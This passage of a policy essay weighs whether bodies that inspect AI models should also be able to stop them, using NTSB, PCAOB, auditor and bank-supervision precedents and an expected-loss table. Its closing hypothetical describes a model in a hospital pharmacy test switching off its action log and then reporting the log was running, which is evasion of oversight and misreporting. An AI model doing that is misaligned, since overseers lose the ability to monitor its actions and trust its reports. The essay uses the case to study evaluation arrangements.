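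To judge the timing of these orders, researchers would need a record of every time an authority's staff proposed a stop, the evidence they had that day, and what the system did afterwards. An authority could keep this record confidential and publish it after a few years. If the systems it left running caused serious harm more often than its staff had estimated, it was stopping too few. Somebody would also have to test whether the danger was real in the systems it did stop, as Anthropic tried to do with Amazon's report.

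## Should the body that inspects also be able to stop a system?

California's motor vehicle department both examined Cruise's account of a crash and suspended the company's permits. In the case of Fable 5, Amazon found the fault and the Commerce Department gave the order. Legislators who write AI rules can give one body both rights, as American law does for bank supervisors, or let one body inspect and another decide, as it does for transport accidents.

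### The case for two bodies

People who want to keep the two rights apart rely mainly on three claims:

1. Companies tell more to people who cannot stop them.
2. An inspector who also makes decisions later has to judge those decisions.
3. A private evaluator with a veto would answer to nobody.

Aviation offers some support for the claim about candour. In 1975 the FAA invited American pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over licences, has therefore collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names. It has received more than two million.

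The FAA's power to suspend pilots nevertheless helps the reporting scheme work, because it gives pilots a reason to report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Besides, a company that hides something from a regulator will also hide it from an inspector who has no power over the company but might publish the information. But even a legal right to demand records cannot make engineers speculate freely about what might be wrong.

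An agency that approved a model has a motive to conclude after an accident that nobody could have foreseen the fault. This is a good reason to have a separate accident investigator, but a weaker reason to deny a stop power to the people who examine a model before release, because another body can review the agency's decision. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could both inspect the Davis-Besse plant and shut it down, and its inspector general still criticised it for leaving the plant running.

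The objection to giving an inspector a veto is stronger when the inspector is a private body such as METR. Nobody elected METR, and a developer that it stopped by mistake would have no obvious court to appeal to. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public must be able to challenge decisions about AI, and that this requires a separation of powers and independent sources of information. If the only people who had examined a model also decided what happened to it, anyone who disagreed would have little evidence with which to challenge the decision.

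*Who Can Say No?* proposes a contract to address this objection. A supervisor inside each leading developer could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. The contract would specify what evidence a stop requires and allow a quick appeal, and the supervisor would have to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop. These rules would make a private stop more acceptable, but the paper acknowledges that a developer facing a very costly stop could withdraw from the contract. The objection is weaker against a public authority that can both inspect and stop systems, because a parliament can question the authority and a court can overrule it.

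### Accident investigators who can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate most of these industries. Congress made it fully independent in 1974. The NTSB can examine wreckage and demand records, but it cannot ground an aircraft or change a safety rule. It sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and others, who decide whether to follow them.

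Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of transportation to answer an NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer. Congress receives a yearly report on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet carried out.

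The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures vary so little that they are probably running totals, which one bad year would barely change. The NTSB also judges for itself whether a response is acceptable, and it may avoid recommending things it expects regulators to reject.

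Regulators act on recommendations less often than recipients overall. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations that the board closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable. For the FAA, the figures were nine and six, and another 60 recommendations were still open after responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000 ended in an unacceptable response or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

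One refusal followed the 2018 crash of a sightseeing helicopter in New York's East River. All five passengers, who had been taking photographs through the open doors, drowned. The operator had used an exception for aerial photography to avoid the stricter rules for commercial flights. The NTSB asked the FAA to put all air tours under one set of national standards and to define aerial photography more narrowly. The FAA pointed instead to a new rule that requires tour operators to manage safety risks systematically. The NTSB replied that this was no substitute, but in 2025 it closed the recommendations because the FAA did not intend to do more.

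The FAA has sometimes acted much faster. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the NTSB reports that the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The final report in January 2026 contained 50 more recommendations. The Air Current reports that the FAA, in its first formal response, put off any change to hourly arrivals at the airport until after an analysis in 2027. In July the NTSB's chair said the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the serious safety gaps, although she praised Congress for its progress (NTSB, July 2026).

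Even an accepted recommendation can take years to be adopted. The NTSB first recommended in 2018 that cockpit voice recorders keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. Its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* notes that the FAA has now adopted the proposal.

The NTSB shows that investigators without the power to stop anything can still change a lot if they have a legal right to the evidence and the regulator has to answer them in public. But the FAA may be right to refuse some of the NTSB's recommendations, because it has to consider what a rule costs and the NTSB does not. The NTSB also usually makes its case after an accident that the public knows about, an advantage that AI evaluators lack before a release.

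### The case for one body

Supporters of a combined body reply that harm can come faster than a second body can act. Knight Capital's losses built up within minutes, and an AI agent could do similar damage before an evaluator could explain the problem to an official. But only an automatic limit is fast enough to stop harm that takes minutes, and a combined body can also be slow. The Federal Reserve had both rights over Silicon Valley Bank and left its memorandum in draft for months, whereas the Commerce Department acted within a day of Amazon's warning.

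Findings can also lose force when one body hands them to another. An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model knows things that rarely fit into a report, such as which results surprised the company's own engineers. The officials who receive the report have to check it from the beginning and may demand more proof than the evaluator did. If the company has removed evidence, they may not be able to check it at all. The best argument for a handover is that the evaluator has to present the evidence clearly enough for someone else to test it, which can expose mistakes. Officials are more likely to find those mistakes if they have their own right to see the evidence.

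Another argument for giving the inspector power to stop a system is that a credible threat works even if it is never used. Banks usually respond to a supervisor's letter because an order could follow, and lenders use a similar threat to bargain with borrowers who break a covenant. But the threat weakens if nobody expects the supervisor to carry it out. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that the Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The inspector also doesn't need to hold the power itself, because a company has just as much to fear if another authority reliably acts on the inspector's findings.

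A government could also misuse a combined body for political ends. Because any large AI system has faults, a government that wanted to punish a developer could order an inspection and use a fault it found to justify a stop. The court finding of retaliation against Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. With two bodies, the government would have to influence both, but this protects the developer only if the law forbids a stop without the inspector's finding. The Commerce Department needed no such finding before it restricted Fable 5.

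Wrongly stopping a system also harms its customers, as it did the hospitals that had been using Fable. An evaluator who builds a reputation by finding dangers may give little weight to that harm. A regulator that answers to elected politicians also hears from customers, though it hears from the developer's lobbyists too.

### Arrangements in between

The mildest way to strengthen inspection would be a law requiring the developer to state publicly, before a release, whether it accepts each of an evaluator's findings and why. The 90 days that the transportation secretary gets to respond would be much too long, and an urgent finding would need an answer within a day or two. The developer could still refuse and release the model, but it could not later claim that nobody had warned it.

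Publishing a fault at once can help attackers, so an AI evaluator could keep a dangerous fault secret for 30 days and publish it if the developer had not fixed it by then. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms in the United States, follows a similar procedure. It at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private, then publishes them if the firm does not fix the problems to its satisfaction within 12 months. In September, it published such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

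Evaluators could also have a duty to alert a regulator. American law gives company auditors a duty of this kind, which works in steps:

1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act tells the company's managers and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the managers do not deal with it properly, the auditor may have to report to the whole board.
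3. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC.
4. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the SEC.

The same law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents. An AI evaluator would need this protection too, and the law would have to override any confidentiality clause in the evaluator's contract. The duty to report would help only if the regulator had someone available who could understand the report. Evaluators might also report every minor fault to avoid blame, so the law would have to define which faults are serious.

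A stronger arrangement makes a clean audit opinion a condition of market access. Companies listed in the United States must file yearly accounts with an auditor's opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept accounts that the auditor considers materially wrong. The auditor cannot delist a company, but a company that cannot get a clean opinion will eventually have trouble staying listed. For AI, the evaluator could confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. A broader opinion that the model was safe would require standards that do not yet exist. The developer might look for a more lenient evaluator, so somebody else should choose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat audit experiment.

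Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a pyramid of escalating measures in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), with persuasion at the bottom, then warnings, fines and prosecution, and the suspension or loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down if it starts to. Companies have a reason to listen to persuasion because they know what comes next, and the regulator saves its harshest measures for the few that resist.

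Ayres and Braithwaite also feared that regulators would become too friendly with the companies. They proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to go to court if the regulator did nothing. This would let the groups inspect a system but not stop it themselves. An AI regulator might have to limit the information it shares with them, since some details about models would help attackers.

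Escalating step by step takes time, which a regulator may not have. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator should be able to skip most of the milder steps. A regulator can also stay on the mildest steps for too long, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank. A deadline for each step would make this less likely.

### Temporary stops that lapse

A temporary stop can combine quick action with a second opinion. The inspector suspends the release, and the suspension ends on a fixed date unless another body confirms it. Similarly, a US federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

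The earlier example of an imperfect test shows when this is worthwhile. One model in ten was dangerous, with €100 million of harm at stake, and the test raised an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Now suppose a second body reviews every alarm and confirms 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. A suspension would cost €3 million if the second body lifts it and the usual €20 million if the second body confirms it.

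| Who can stop the model | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|
| The inspector, immediately | €5.4 million |
| The second body, if no harm occurs during its review | €4.8 million |
| The second body, if a fifth of the harm occurs during its review | €6.2 million |
| The inspector suspends, then the second body confirms or lifts | €5.0 million |

The review prevents many wrong stops, but harm during a delay soon outweighs this benefit. If more than about 9 per cent of the harm occurs during the review, the inspector should be able to stop the model alone. The temporary stop costs slightly more than a review that causes no harmful delay, but it does not depend on the second body being fast. The second body does still have to judge each alarm independently, because if officials confirmed every alarm, the expected loss would return to €5.4 million.

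Aviation has a related arrangement in which the accident investigator reviews the regulator's orders. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency, and the holder can appeal to the NTSB, which investigates accidents. According to the NTSB, one of its judges must hold a hearing within 30 days, and the full board must decide any further appeal within 60 days of the original filing. The NTSB received 68 emergency cases in 2025. In nine petitions, the holder disputed that there was an emergency, and the judges granted one. But these orders do not expire on their own, so a pilot who cannot afford to appeal stays grounded.

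### How American inspectors gained access in China

The PCAOB inspects audit firms, both American and foreign, whose clients' shares trade in the United States. China, unlike other countries, long refused to let its audit firms share their working papers with foreign regulators, according to Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*. China said it was protecting state secrets. So American inspectors could not check the auditors of Chinese companies that were raising money from American investors. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, revealed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales.

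Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. *Beyond Compliance* (2025) describes it as closing a long-standing gap in investor protection. The law works in four steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting or investigating audit firms completely.
2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If a company is on the SEC's list for enough years in a row, the SEC must prohibit trading in its shares in the United States. The limit was three years until Congress cut it to two in December 2022, as PCAOB (2022) reported.
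4. The PCAOB considers at least once a year whether the facts have changed.

This law gives the two rights to separate agencies. The PCAOB decides only the factual question of whether it can inspect, and if it can't, the SEC has to apply the consequence. Neither agency has to prove that a company's accounts are false.

In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect completely in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 200 companies faced removal from American exchanges, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. In August 2022 American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to examine, see complete audit papers and question staff. The PCAOB's chair called the agreement only a first step that her inspectors had to test (PCAOB, August 2022). They arrived in Hong Kong the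 next month. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations, as Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported. The PCAOB's first published reports found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed.

The PCAOB's chair said only the pressure from Congress had made this possible. She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her claim. China had refused for years and agreed when its companies were approaching a deadline. However, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. Some of the companies with the most sensitive papers may have avoided inspection by delisting.

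The access has lasted, although American politicians doubt its quality. A December 2025 copy of the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no determination in effect. In July 2025 senators sent the SEC a letter asking for a briefing on access and auditing standards in China (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). The SEC's chair told the Senate in February that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, observed inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side said it would not lower its standards and continued full access was essential (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查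 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

An AI version would need to offer something that developers want as much as Chinese companies wanted American investors. Access to European customers or government contracts might be enough. The arrangement would also need to define full access. If that definition followed the 2022 agreement, inspectors would read the evidence without redactions, question employees whom the company had not selected, and choose which models to examine, including those used only internally. None of the recent agreements with OpenAI's or Anthropic's evaluators guarantees all of this.

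The time limit would have to be much shorter, because a developer can release several models in two years. Perhaps a developer that refused access would have 30 days to grant it before it had to stop selling new models. Customers would need longer to replace a model they already relied on. The developer would also need a quick way to appeal the inspectors' finding, since a mistaken claim that it was hiding something could cost it billions.

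Such a law would not by itself stop a dangerous model whose developer cooperated fully. But inspectors would not have to prove a model dangerous for the threat to have an effect, which is useful while people still disagree about how to measure danger.

### Two days before a release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on Thursday at 10 a.m. Forty-eight hours before the release, an outside evaluator finishes 200 trials of the model working as an agent in a copy of a hospital's pharmacy system. In six of them, the model turned off the log of its actions and then reported that the log was running. The developer's engineers think a bug in the test software caused this. Repeating the trials with new software would take five days.

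| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | Who decides about Thursday | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Publish, after any redactions | Developer | Release goes ahead, with bad press |
| Duty to answer | Demand a public answer by Wednesday night | Developer | Release goes ahead, with the engineers' reasons on record |
| Duty to alert | Send the results to a regulator | Regulator, if it has a stop power | Depends on whether officials can judge the results in a day |
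| Clean opinion required | Withhold the opinion | Nobody can approve the release without it | Release waits for new trials |
| Escalating measures | Inform the regulator | Regulator | A warning, or a release without use as an agent |
| Temporary stop | Suspend the release for seven days | Evaluator first, then a public authority | New trials finish before the suspension ends |
| One body with both rights | Order a stop | Evaluator, subject to appeal | Release waits until the evaluator is satisfied |
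| Law on access | Report any refusal of access | Developer, if it has given full access | Release goes ahead |

The White House accord would leave the decision about Thursday within the company.

The temporary stop suits this case best. The two sides disagree about a fact that five more days of testing can settle, and a week's delay does much less harm before a release than after hospitals have started to depend on the model. If the new trials show that the test software was at fault, the suspension lapses and the developer has lost a week. If the model switches off the record again, the authority can support a longer stop with better evidence than the evaluator had on Tuesday.

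A private evaluator could still misuse this power by suspending every release. To limit this, the law could allow only one suspension per model, require written evidence, and have the authority publish how often it confirmed each evaluator's suspensions. The developer could also reduce its risk of delay by letting the evaluator start earlier, because a fault found in March is unlikely to postpone a release planned for June.
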